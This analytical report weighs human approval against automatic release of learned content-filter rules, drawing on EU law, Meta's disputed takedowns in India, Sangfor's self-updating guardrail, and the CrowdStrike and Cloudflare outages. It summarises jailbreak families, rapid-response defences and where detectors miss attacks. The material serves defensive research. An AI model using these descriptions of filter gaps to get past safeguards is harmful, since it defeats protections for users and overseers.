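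The Digital Services Act already applies and matters more to platforms. Under Article 15, a company that moderates content must publish a report at least once a year. The report must describe any automated moderation, state its purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 17 entitles affected users to a statement of reasons, which must disclose any use of automation in detecting the content or making the decision. This requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in high volume. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means.

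These duties make a learned rule easier to challenge after it has blocked something. They don't stop the rule from taking effect, and a platform can satisfy Article 20 by restoring each wrongly removed post without changing the rule. A company may still choose human approval if it finds that the easiest way to produce the explanations and records the law requires.

### India's request to Meta

In August 2026, the Indian government asked Meta to involve people before its platforms remove content. The dispute began with a video that Prime Minister Narendra Modi posted on 23 July, addressed to students protesting about leaked examination papers. Facebook took it down for five hours, according to *Need a human touch* (Aryan, 2026). Reports differ about the cause. The Express Tribune's *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi's post* (2026) says Meta blamed an "operational error", whereas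 Financial Express' *Meta apologises to IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* says the company blamed its automated filters. A source who attended a meeting with Meta told Aryan that the system had mistaken the video for a deepfake because of a sudden surge in visitors (*Meta apologises to Vaishnaw over erroneous takedown of PM Modi's post*).

Officials and Meta executives met several times between 5 and 10 August. According to Aryan's unnamed sources, the government told Meta that it should not remove users' content solely on an AI system's decision. Outlook Business' *India vs Meta* (2026), also citing government sources, describes a narrower demand for human involvement in sensitive cases. Those sources denied that the government had told Meta to overhaul its algorithm completely.

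An official supported the request with the example of a government department's Facebook post announcing the extradition of fugitives who supported Khalistan, a proposed independent Sikh state. The official said that automated moderation removed the post because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan", and that a human reviewer would have prevented the mistake. Meta's systems, the official said, were trained to detect only "static" keywords. Neither Meta nor the ministry answered Aryan's questions.

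Meta's published explanations from 2020 and 2023 contradict the official's general description. Singh reports in *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts* that Meta says it trains its systems to consider the context of a post, including the combination of text and images, and doesn't rely only on a fixed list of words. The systems may remove a post automatically when they are nearly certain that it breaks the rules. People review less certain cases, in an order that depends on the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. Reviewers also handle some appeals, and their decisions help train the systems. These explanations predate the incident by years and can't establish why one particular post disappeared.

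If software had learned to remove every post containing "pro-Khalistan", human approval might have prevented the error, because an approver would have had a good chance of noticing that journalists, courts and the police also use the word. But nobody has shown that software learned such a rule. Meta's staff could have written the list of keywords, in which case people had already accepted the rule and the error happened anyway. Meta's account is consistent with it using both keyword rules and trained classifiers. If a classifier removed the post, an approver would have had no keyword rule to read and would have seen only test results, which would have revealed the problem only if the test included official announcements about separatists.

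The same uncertainty applies to Modi's video. An approver could easily have rejected a written rule that treated a surge in visitors as a sign of a deepfake, since a prime minister's posts often attract surges. Nobody would have seen the same rule if it had been encoded in a classifier's weights.

India's request concerns individual removals. Someone who read the extradition announcement would probably have left it online, but the rule would have stayed the same. Meeting the request would also require a person to review every removal, which is far more work than approving rules. Meta promised to be "extremely careful" with prominent people's verified accounts, but that doesn't protect an ordinary user whose post contains the same word.

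### When approval fails

Approval can become a formality. An approver who has seen a hundred well-tested rules and never had reason to reject one may start to look only at the score. Article 14 describes this tendency but gives no way to measure it, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for "effective" oversight remain hard to define. A law that required approval could therefore result in many rules being approved with little scrutiny.

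An operator can test whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally putting rules with known faults in the queue and counting how often approvers reject them. It can also make approvers write down, for each rule, a harmless message it might block, which is hard to do without reading the rule. These checks take time, but an operator that skips them has little basis for claiming that its approval process works.

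Careful people can also approve bad rules, because the wording may not reveal the harm, as with Uber's second list. A practitioner quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. According to Outlook Business, Indian government sources complained to the news agency ANI that Meta's offshore moderators often fail to understand India's languages and culture. An approver with the same gaps in local knowledge might see nothing wrong with a rule against "pro-Khalistan".

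Supporters can answer that human approval supplements the automatic tests. Suppose that software drafts 100 bad rules, the tests reject 90, and an approver rejects half of the remaining 10. Five bad rules then go live, compared with 10 under automatic deployment. This calculation assumes that the approver catches faults that the tests miss. An approver who trusts the test score will pass all 10, and the review will only delay deployment. The approver will also reject some good rules, and each mistaken rejection leaves an attack unblocked until someone revises the rule or reverses the decision.

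## The case for approval at selected points and automatic release within limits

An operator can ask people to make the decisions that software makes badly, such as whether a group of odd messages is really an attack, and let software handle whatever stays within limits that people have set. Sangfor works roughly this way. Since April 2026 it has updated its filter mainly through a pipeline called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), in which staff confirm each threat and software does most of the rest.

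### From a confirmed threat to a new filter

A round of SESG begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat and give the software at least 30 examples and a written description of what counts as that threat. For gambling, the description covers coaching people to bet or cheat and encouraging them to gamble. The software uses this description to write training examples and to check them, so a mistake in it would affect both steps.

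Ming and colleagues describe five steps that then run without people:

1. Generation. Three language models write about 4,000 examples. If the threat is a disguise, such as classical Chinese, the software infers the rewriting rules from the staff's examples and applies them to plain requests, harmful and harmless, from Sangfor's own collection. If the threat is a new subject, the models imitate the staff's examples directly.
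2. Validation. The software checks the format and label of each example and then the batch as a whole. A disguise, for instance, has to appear in all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm. Examples that fail go back for repair.
3. Rebalancing. The current filter judges every example eight times. The software keeps all the examples that the filter ever gets wrong or judges with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones.
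4. Retraining. The software trains a new filter from the original base model, using the examples it kept in this round and in all earlier ones.
5. Routing. The software tests the new filter and chooses the next step from the table.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90% | Write new training examples and try again |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95%, and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points | Deploy the new filter |
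| Anything else | Run a corrective round of training and test again |

After a second failure, the software hands the threat over to people.

Rebalancing greatly reduces wrong blocks. In the gambling round, a filter trained only on the difficult examples blocked 8.77% of the harmless test messages, compared with 1.50% when the software also kept some easy ones. Most of the difficult examples were harmful, because the old filter had been missing gambling content, so training on them alone made the new filter block too much.

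Unlike Lattice's acceptance test, the deployment rule has a fixed minimum score and checks each earlier threat separately. It still leaves a lot of room for wrong blocks because it has no ceiling on false positives. Sangfor's gambling test contains 357 harmful and 399 harmless messages. A filter that caught every harmful message could wrongly block 37 of the harmless ones, or 9.3%, and still score 95%, which is enough to pass the rule. The filter that Sangfor deployed did much better than that.

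The limit on earlier threats has a similar weakness. Because the software compares each version only with the one before it, a score could fall by 5 points in every round. Sangfor's published scores show no such decline. The filter scored 96.65% when it first learned to detect classical Chinese, and 96.24% five rounds later.

### What Sangfor's figures show

People spend about two hours on each threat, confirming it and preparing the examples and description. Generation takes about five hours, validation and rebalancing three, and training six, which makes 16 hours in total. Two of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail also needed the corrective round, which brought the total for each to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat. These figures measure elapsed time, so they show how much sooner protection arrives, but not how much work the staff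 save.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 threats that the filter needed to learn, and SESG dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages. The retrained filter failed its tests twice, and staff took over.

These figures come from the company that sells the filter, and the main test messages come from its own traffic. Ming and colleagues also tried three published attacks that SESG had not trained on, and the latest version's F1 scores ranged from 92.36% to 97.08%. Those test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the scores don't reflect any tendency to block harmless ones. With no false positives, F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so an F1 of 92.36% means that the filter caught about 86% of the attacks. The result is good evidence that SESG learns more than the wording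 of its own examples, but it doesn't show how the filter handles harmless messages.

According to Ming and colleagues, having a human decide at the start keeps the evidence clean and makes the loop harder to poison. Automatic detection can also miss a threat altogether, as AdaptiveGuard, which starts its own updates, did with two of the six threats. SESG bases everything it does in a round on the 30 examples and their description, so spending two hours on those probably prevents more errors than spending two hours reading some of the 4,000 generated examples.

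Ming and colleagues claim that humans act at only two points, to confirm a threat and to take over one that SESG cannot handle. But they also write that the pace of updates depends on how quickly threats surface and how quickly they "clear release review". They don't explain who does this review or what it covers, and the 16-hour total includes no time for it. If a person has to agree to each new version, Sangfor approves every learned rule, and its results support approval of every rule as much as approval at selected points. If software does the review, Sangfor has put 14 updates into service without anyone approving the updates themselves.

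### Limits that people approve in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. A program that reads scans may improve with retraining, but a new application for every update would take a long time. In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make any change the plan covers without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs one.

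The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The table shows how the marketplace might use them for rules against scams.

| Part of the plan | Example for the marketplace |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Software may add or edit text patterns that hold back messages containing both a link and a request for payment. It may not act on other messages, close accounts or retrain the filter. |
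| How to develop, test and release them | Each pattern runs in shadow mode for a day. People check 300 of the messages it would have held. The pattern then goes to 1% of traffic, 10% and finally all of it. |
| An assessment of their impact | The likeliest harm is that sellers can't discuss delivery charges. The marketplace keeps held messages for a week so that it can still deliver them. |

A manager approves the plan once, and software can then release dozens of patterns under it. Any rule outside the plan goes to a person.

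The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable arrangement for high-risk systems. Developers must show through a conformity assessment that such a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes a system makes as it learns do not count as a substantial modification if the developer determined them beforehand and the original assessment covered them. Operators of content filters can copy this method even where the Act doesn't apply to them.

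A change can comply with its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates each patient's risk before an operation. Other programs use the rating to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to set alarms on the ward. An update allowed by the first program's plan changes the ratings, and the ward alarms become less reliable although nobody has altered them. The marketplace would have the same problem if a separate program closed the account of any seller with five held messages. A new pattern that followed the plan could then cause accounts to be closed, which the plan forbids.

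CERRE also points out that developers choose how broadly to define the changes they want assessed in advance. A plan for a content filter could allow any change that raised F1, which would amount to automatic deployment, or it could list exact patterns, which would amount to approval of every rule. Official advice on how broad a plan should be is limited, and in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

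Unlike medical software, a content filter also faces opponents who look for gaps in the plan. If scammers discover that the marketplace's software may act only on messages with links, they can spell out the web address in words. A person would then have to widen the plan, so approval in advance saves time only against the kinds of attack that somebody foresaw.

### Sorting rules by the harm they could do

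An operator can also vary its checks according to what would happen if a rule were wrong. That depends on the rule's reach (the number of messages, people and products it affects), its severity (the harm to someone it wrongly catches) and its reversibility (how fully the operator can undo that harm). The table shows a possible division into three tiers.

| | Software releases the rule | A person checks the shadow log before release | A person approves both the rule and its release |
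|---|---|---|---|
| Example | For seven days, show a warning beside messages that link to one web address that staff have confirmed as fraudulent | Hold messages that match the parcel pattern | Block false claims about which country owns an island |
| Reach | A few hundred messages a day | All messages on the marketplace | Every product that uses the filter |
| Severity | A reader sees an unnecessary warning | A buyer waits for a message | People cannot discuss a political question freely |
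| Reversibility | Almost complete | Good, if the operator keeps the messages and delivers them later | Poor, because a public debate has moved on |

The worst of the three properties should determine a rule's tier. A rule that closes the account of anyone who sends a particular image might affect only ten people a year, but one of them could lose a business because of a mistake. Averaging the rule's severity with its reach would obscure why it needs human approval.

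A rule's tier shouldn't depend on how the software that wrote the rule describes it. If a language model writes a pattern that is broader than intended, its description will probably repeat the mistake. The operator can instead measure the rule's reach from the shadow log and judge its severity from the action it takes, such as showing a warning, holding a message or closing an account.

Retrained weights are hard to assign to a tier because training against one threat can change a filter's decisions about any content. After Sangfor's filter was retrained against gambling, its F1 fell from 77.75% to 73.76% on a public moderation benchmark from OpenAI and rose from 89.21% to 92.43% on a Chinese safety benchmark. SESG's published deployment rule covers only the new threat and earlier ones, so it would not have prevented a larger drop on either benchmark. A retrained filter should therefore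 go in at least the middle tier, even if the threat that prompted the retraining was narrow.

### Limiting the damage from a bad rule

The log from shadow mode cannot show how people will react to a rule. Sellers don't complain about blocks that haven't happened, and scammers have no reason to rewrite messages that still get through. The attack also continues while the rule stays in shadow mode.

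Staged release does produce those reactions, and it limits the number of people a fault can affect. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless messages. At full scale it would block about 2,000 of the marketplace's million messages a day, but at 1% of traffic it would block only about 20. The fault is also easier to miss at that stage. If one sender in fifty complains, full release would bring 40 complaints a day, but the 1% stage would bring one every two or three days. An operator that widens the release after one day without complaints has learned very little about this kind of fault.

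Choosing the least important customers for the first 1% limits the harm, but they may write about different things from everyone else. A random selection of accounts better predicts the effects of full release. Selecting accounts instead of individual messages also avoids blocking only some of a seller's identical replies, which would confuse the seller and make complaints harder to interpret.

Rollback can start automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, for example if the number of blocks doubles in an hour. An operator can remove one faulty text pattern and keep the other rules, but rolling back retrained weights removes everything the filter has learned since the earlier version. Sangfor reduces this problem by training each version from the base model, so a discarded round doesn't affect the next version. But if staff discovered after the sixth round that the second had gone wrong,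 going back to version one would also remove what the filter learned in rounds three to six. To keep that learning, they would have to remove the faulty examples and train again, which takes about six hours.

An expiry date removes a rule even if no measurement crosses a limit. The parcel scam might disappear within a month, while the pattern against it could block sellers for years. With a 30-day expiry, the pattern lapses unless the operator renews it. Renewal should require new evidence, such as recent scams that only this pattern caught, because otherwise the operator may renew everything out of caution. The expired pattern can go back into shadow mode in case the scam returns. Expiry dates don't suit retrained weights, because no single part of the filter contains what it learned about parcels.

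### What a clean test can rule out

Each of these safeguards eventually requires someone to decide that a rule has made few enough errors to continue. Finding no errors does not prove that there are none. If a rule wrongly blocks a share p of harmless messages, the chance that n randomly chosen harmless messages include no wrong block is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

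(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table applies the formula to tests in which no harmless message was blocked.

| Harmless messages checked | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | Possible wrong blocks per million harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5.4% | 54,000 |
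| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,795 | 0.17% | 1,700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Seeing no additional wrongful blocks in a test of 1,000 messages therefore does not rule out a rule that wrongly blocks an extra 0.2% of messages. With such a rule, about 13.5% of these tests would still show no additional wrongful blocks.

Sangfor's smallest and largest test sets for the six threats contain 56 and 1,795 harmless messages. The smallest concerns dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak. But the formula assumes a random sample of the relevant traffic, and Sangfor chose many of its harmless messages because an earlier filter had wrongly blocked them or because staff had written them to be difficult. The bounds apply to messages of that kind, and the error rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

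Shadow mode makes it easier to check for wrong blocks, because all of them appear in the log. Suppose a rule would have blocked 1,000 of a day's million messages. If reviewers check 300 of those at random and find no mistake, then at most about 1% of the rule's blocks are wrong, which is 10 messages a day or 0.001% of traffic. They would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen harmless messages to reach the same bound. Reviewers can't narrow the search for missed attacks in this way, because those lie somewhere among the 999,000 messages that the rule passed.

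### What failed at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

The security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have published accounts of three updates that passed or bypassed their automated checks and then failed on a large scale. The failures came from faults in how the companies released updates, and none came from software learning a bad rule.

CrowdStrike sells software that detects attacks on computers. Its engineers write patterns of suspicious behaviour, and the company sends these to customers without changing the software. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent two new patterns, and Windows computers began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

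The definition of this type of pattern listed 21 items of information to compare, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch escaped notice. The 12 automated test cases and the patterns released in March and April all accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look for it. The program that validated new patterns also assumed that all 21 items would be available. One of the July patterns was the first to require a specific value for the 21st item, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing item.

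Before the failure, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, but sent patterns to all customers at once, relying on the March tests, the validator and the success of earlier patterns. Rollback protected only the computers that had not yet received the update. Many others kept restarting and crashing, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's installations to come back online. CrowdStrike has since tested every new pattern before release, sent patterns out in stages with a waiting period between them, and let customers choose when to receive them.

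Cloudflare's failure of 18 November 2025 involved a system closer to a content filter that updates itself. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits to examine, and software generated a new one every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions caused the software to list traits more than once. The file normally held about 60 traits, but the faulty version exceeded the maximum of 200 and crashed the program that read it.

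The database change took place at 11:05 UTC, and an automated test detected errors at 11:31. Staff didn't stop the new files until 14:24, and most traffic recovered at 14:30. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated, which led staff to suspect an attack. Servers with an older version of Cloudflare's software didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many genuine visitors. A check for crashes would miss this fault.

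On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to its filter to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its internal tool for testing new rules could not handle the change, so staff turned the tool off through a separate system that reached every server within seconds. The switch they used was designed for disabling faulty rules, but nobody had used it on this kind of rule before, and it set off a bug that had existed for years. Cloudflare (2025) says that the fault lasted about 25 minutes and that the affected customers represented about 28% of its web traffic. An operator that depends on rollback therefore has to test the rollback mechanism on every kind of rule it may need to remove.

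Cloudflare then extended its staged releases to most internal configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes automatic health checks and rollback at each stage, and programs that keep the last working file if they cannot read a new one. The company believes these measures would have confined the November fault to a small percentage of traffic. Removing people from a process also carried risks. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, which Cloudflare (2026) traces to an attempt, under the same safety programme, to automate a task that staff had done by hand.

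Requiring a person to approve every update would probably not have prevented the earlier failures. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, so it would have needed 288 approvals a day. An automatic limit on the number of traits would have caught the fault more reliably than a tired reviewer. At CrowdStrike, people wrote the pattern that triggered the failure. A reviewer would have found it reasonable, because the error was in the software that read it.

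CrowdStrike's patterns and its validator agreed because both relied on the same wrong number, a risk that Lattice also runs by using one model for every step. The patterns that had worked in the spring never used one of the items, so their success was no evidence about that item. Similarly, a hundred successful rules against scams are little evidence of how the first rule that closes accounts will perform, so automatic release should cover only the kinds of change that the operator has already tested.

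The main difference is that a crash is obvious within minutes, whereas a filter that blocks the wrong messages keeps running normally. Staged release with health checks would have limited all three failures, but it can stop a bad learned rule only if the operator measures wrong blocks at each stage, which takes time. In its November account, Cloudflare called frequent and rapid updates critical because attackers change tactics quickly. A month later, in its plan for preventing further outages, it described near-instant release as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare did not estimate in either document how many attacks would get through while an update waited for its next stage.

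## What waiting for approval costs during an attack

While a rule waits for approval, every attack it would have stopped gets through. The number depends on the attack and the length of the wait. The wait is only part of the time an operator takes to respond.

### The four parts of response time

Detection runs from the first successful attack until the operator recognises it. Learning covers collecting examples, producing the rule and testing it. Approval runs from the moment a tested rule is ready until a person agrees to it, and release runs from that agreement until the rule covers all traffic. An hour's delay does the same harm in any of these four stages, so removing the approval step helps much only if approval takes up a large share of the total time.

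Approval's share of the total delay depends mostly on the form of the rule. Sangfor's software takes about 14 hours to produce a retrained filter, after two hours of staff time, so two more hours for approval would lengthen the response by an eighth. A language model can write and test a text pattern in minutes, in which case the same two hours would be nearly the whole delay. Release can take longer than producing the rule and approving it. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe ran in shadow mode for a month, so a day's wait for approval would add little to the delay.

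Sangfor's timings begin when staff start to confirm a threat, which may be long after the first attack succeeded, and end before the release review. Even if the review is short, the wait for a reviewer may be long. Suppose that the marketplace's reviewers work from 9 to 5 on weekdays and approve every rule the moment they see it. A rule that is ready just after 5 on a Friday waits 64 hours. If rules become ready at random times of the week, the average wait is about 15 hours, nearly as long as a whole round at Sangfor. Having someone on call at nights and weekends could cut the wait to minutes.

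Approval can also run alongside other steps. If every rule spends a day in shadow mode anyway, a reviewer who reads the rule and its log during that day adds no delay.

### Learning from one example

A filter can need very little evidence to learn a new rule. In November 2024, when research usually aimed to build a filter that resists every jailbreak, Peng and colleagues proposed an alternative called rapid response. It accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to block the rest of their kind soon afterwards. They proposed it partly because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

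Peng and colleagues tested six families of attack: automated rewriting of a prompt, requests nested inside another task, instructions to relax the model's rules, long runs of examples in which a model complies, gradual escalation over several turns, and ciphers. They gave the defence a few successful attacks from each family, then measured how often new attacks of the same kind succeeded and how often altered versions did.

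The researchers compared five ways of updating the defence: text patterns, retraining, stored examples, a small classifier trained on embeddings, and a sentence added to each user's prompt to neutralise the attack. After one example from each attack family, retraining cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Much of this reduction came from machine-written imitations of each example. Attacks on the retrained filter succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests without the imitations, and about 1.3% with the full set.

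All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, an increase Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. Retraining caused the smallest increase, but the harmless test requests came from the same public collection as those used in training, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped the retrained filter.

"Rapid" refers to the number of examples, since the experiment did not measure response time in hours. The experiment started after detection, on the assumption that the operator could recognise a successful jailbreak once the reply had gone out, and ended before approval and release. The result shows that a shortage of examples need not delay a response, but it gives no direct evidence on whether skipping approval would save much time.

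*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) followed a jailbreak detector as attacks changed and found that weekly retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on true labels. Accuracy fell when retraining was less frequent. An approval that takes a day would do little harm to a weekly cycle, but a backlog that made the cycle monthly would do more, because an outdated detector would also be labelling the examples for the next round.

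### What laboratories say about their speed

Measured response times from the large AI laboratories are hard to find. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it said it expected new jailbreaks and would need to "rapidly iterate and improve" its systems. Its approach was to make the model harder to jailbreak, detect the jailbreaks that still occurred, and improve the defences in response. An Anthropic safeguards report lists rapid response as one of six measures, along with real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, threat intelligence and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses.

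These descriptions show that speed is part of the plan, but not how many hours pass between a successful jailbreak and a working fix, or how many of those hours a rule spends waiting for approval. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours is more informative, despite its gaps.

Waiting for approval does less harm when other safeguards back up the filter. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, Anthropic describes classifiers as one layer among several. If the model itself refuses most of the requests that a filter misses, fewer attacks succeed per hour while a new rule awaits approval, so the operator can take longer to review it. A marketplace has less time if its filter is the only obstacle between a scammer and a buyer.

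### Fast learning without detection

Quick learning doesn't help against an attack that the system fails to notice. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that starts a small update to itself for each prompt it counts as new. The filter measures how far each prompt's embedding lies from those of typical safe and unsafe prompts. In the best-performing version, a prompt counted as new if it lay farther away than 99% of the training prompts did.

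In tests by Yang and colleagues, the detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types. The filter then typically reached its best performance against a type after two updates, each on a single prompt, though the slowest type took 38 updates. Encoded prompts and prompts translated into Zulu were among the hardest to learn, which fits Sangfor's one failure, an attack in a language with little training text. But the tests measured learning speed only on jailbreaks that the detector had caught.

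When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, its detector flagged no examples of false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice. Both threats consist of ordinary sentences, and the detector looks for unusual ones. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on these two threats stayed at 18.80% and 70.05%, compared with about 99% for Sangfor's filter. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on all of them anyway, so in real use it would have had fewer examples to learn from. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard to recognise new jailbreaks and not new subjects, but an operator has to deal with both.

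False alarms also slow detection. The published precision of 96.8% implies that the detector flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts in the test. At that rate, the marketplace would get about 35,000 false alarms a day, and a person or program would have to separate the real attacks from them before the system could produce a sound rule.

Sangfor learns of new kinds of harmful content mainly when a customer notices them, for example when a bank sees requests for gambling advice getting through. If detection takes five days and approval takes eight hours, halving the detection time would save 60 hours, while removing approval would save eight.

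### When there was no time to ask

Computer worms, which copy themselves from one vulnerable computer to another, are the clearest case in which human approval was too slow. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out how fast a defence had to react. Their reaction time includes detecting the worm, informing every participating network, and activating the block.

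They modelled their first simulated worm on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. If i is the share of vulnerable computers already infected, the worm spreads according to

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

β is the rate at which one infected computer finds new victims while nearly all the vulnerable computers are still uninfected. Each infected computer tried 10 random addresses a second out of 2³² (about 4.3 billion), of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable computers. That gives β = 10 × 360,000 / 2³² per second, or about three victims an hour. While i is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential, so a fixed delay allows far more damage than it would in a steady attack.

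The required reaction time also depended on what the defence blocked. A list of infected addresses had to include each infected computer before it infected another, which left 20 minutes. A content filter that recognised the worm's code needed one update to stop every copy, so it could take up to two hours and still keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable computers. Against a worm ten times as fast, the filter had to react within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and against one a hundred times as fast, within about two minutes. Code-Red had shown that system administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

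Even these limits were optimistic, because they assumed that every network installed the filter at the same moment. When only the 100 best-connected internet providers did so, no reaction time was short enough to keep infections from the worm ten times as fast as Code-Red below 18%.

A real worm soon exceeded those speeds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and at first doubled in size every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in little more than two minutes. The worm slowed only because its own traffic clogged the networks, and it still reached over 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites had blocked it within an hour. Although that was quick for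 people, it was far too late to limit the infection, but the blocks did reduce the traffic from infected computers.

Slammer was also unusually safe to block, because the network port it used carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the port for web pages, filtering that port could have done more harm than the worm. Automatic blocking was attractive both because Slammer spread too fast for a person to approve a filter first and because a mistaken filter would have done little harm.

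Attacks on content filters resemble computer worms in that once somebody finds a jailbreak or scam message that works, others can easily copy it, and one good rule can then stop all the copies. But a worm spreads by itself, while a jailbreak usually needs one person to pass it on and another to use it, so an attack that spreads by word of mouth grows over hours or days. A scammer with a thousand accounts can start at full speed, but the rate then stays roughly level unless the scammer adds more accounts. The closest equivalent to a worm would be a message that made AI agents forward it to other agents, and a human approver might well be too slow to stop it.

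Finding a new attack on a strong filter can also take a long time. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would reliably extract detailed answers to all the test questions about weapons. We can infer little from this about how fast a jailbreak would spread once someone found it.

Unlike the defenders of 2003, who needed thousands of separate administrators to act, an operator that runs its own filter can apply a new rule to all its traffic at once, as soon as one on-call reviewer approves it. The 24 hours that administrators needed in 2001 is therefore a poor estimate of how long approval takes for a content filter.

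### The break-even point

For attacks slower than a worm, an operator can compare the expected harm of waiting with the expected harm of skipping approval:

- cost of waiting = successful attacks per hour that the rule would stop × hours of approval delay × harm of each attack
- cost of skipping approval = chance of a bad rule that review would have caught × wrongful blocks per hour × hours until discovery × harm of each block

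Suppose that a rule would stop 50 attacks an hour and that approval takes eight hours. Waiting then lets through 50 × 8 = 400 attacks. Suppose also that the rule has a 5% chance of containing a fault that a reviewer would catch, that a faulty rule wrongly blocks 200 messages an hour (about 0.5% of the marketplace's traffic), and that nobody discovers the fault for 72 hours. Skipping approval then causes 0.05 × 200 × 72 = 720 wrongful blocks on average. If a wrongful block does as much harm as a successful attack, the operator should wait. If the operator would discover the fault within 24 hours, the average falls to at most 240 wrongful blocks, and the operator should release the rule at once. Discovery can take far longer than 72 hours, because a filter's own data may make a wrong rule look right.

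The longest approval delay worth accepting is the one at which the two costs are equal. In this example, it is 14.4 hours if discovery takes 72 hours and 4.8 hours if it takes 24. When reviewers work only office hours, the average wait is 15 hours, which exceeds both limits. A reviewer who answers within an hour is well within both.

The answer depends on how much harm each attack does. The table measures harm in wrongful blocks, so a weight of 0.1 means ten successful attacks are as bad as one wrongful block. The assumptions about the faulty rule stay the same, so the harm from skipping approval is 240 or 720 wrongful blocks in every row.

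| Attack | Attacks stopped per hour | Harm of each attack | Cost of waiting 8 hours | Longest worthwhile delay (24-hour discovery) | Longest worthwhile delay (72-hour discovery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a chatbot to swear | 50 | 0.1 | 40 | 48 hours | 144 hours |
| Parcel scam | 50 | 1 | 400 | 4.8 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Detailed help with a weapon of mass destruction | 0.01 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes |

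In the last row, an attack succeeds only once in 100 hours on average, but the harm is so great that even a short wait is unacceptable. This result depends on the weight of 100,000, which nobody can measure. Someone who set the weight at 1,000 would accept a 24-hour delay when discovery takes 24 hours.

Even without a wait for approval, learned rules may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful output can do great damage, because the system learns only after an attack has succeeded. Rapid response is better suited to attacks that need a long series of exchanges, or to attackers who try a jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous. If one success would be disastrous, the operator needs strong protection beforehand and a way to suspend the affected type of request as soon as it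 sees a breach.

The calculation for the parcel scam assumes a steady attack. If attacks start at 50 an hour and double every d hours, the number that get through during a delay of D hours is

50 × (d / ln 2) × (2^(D/d) − 1)

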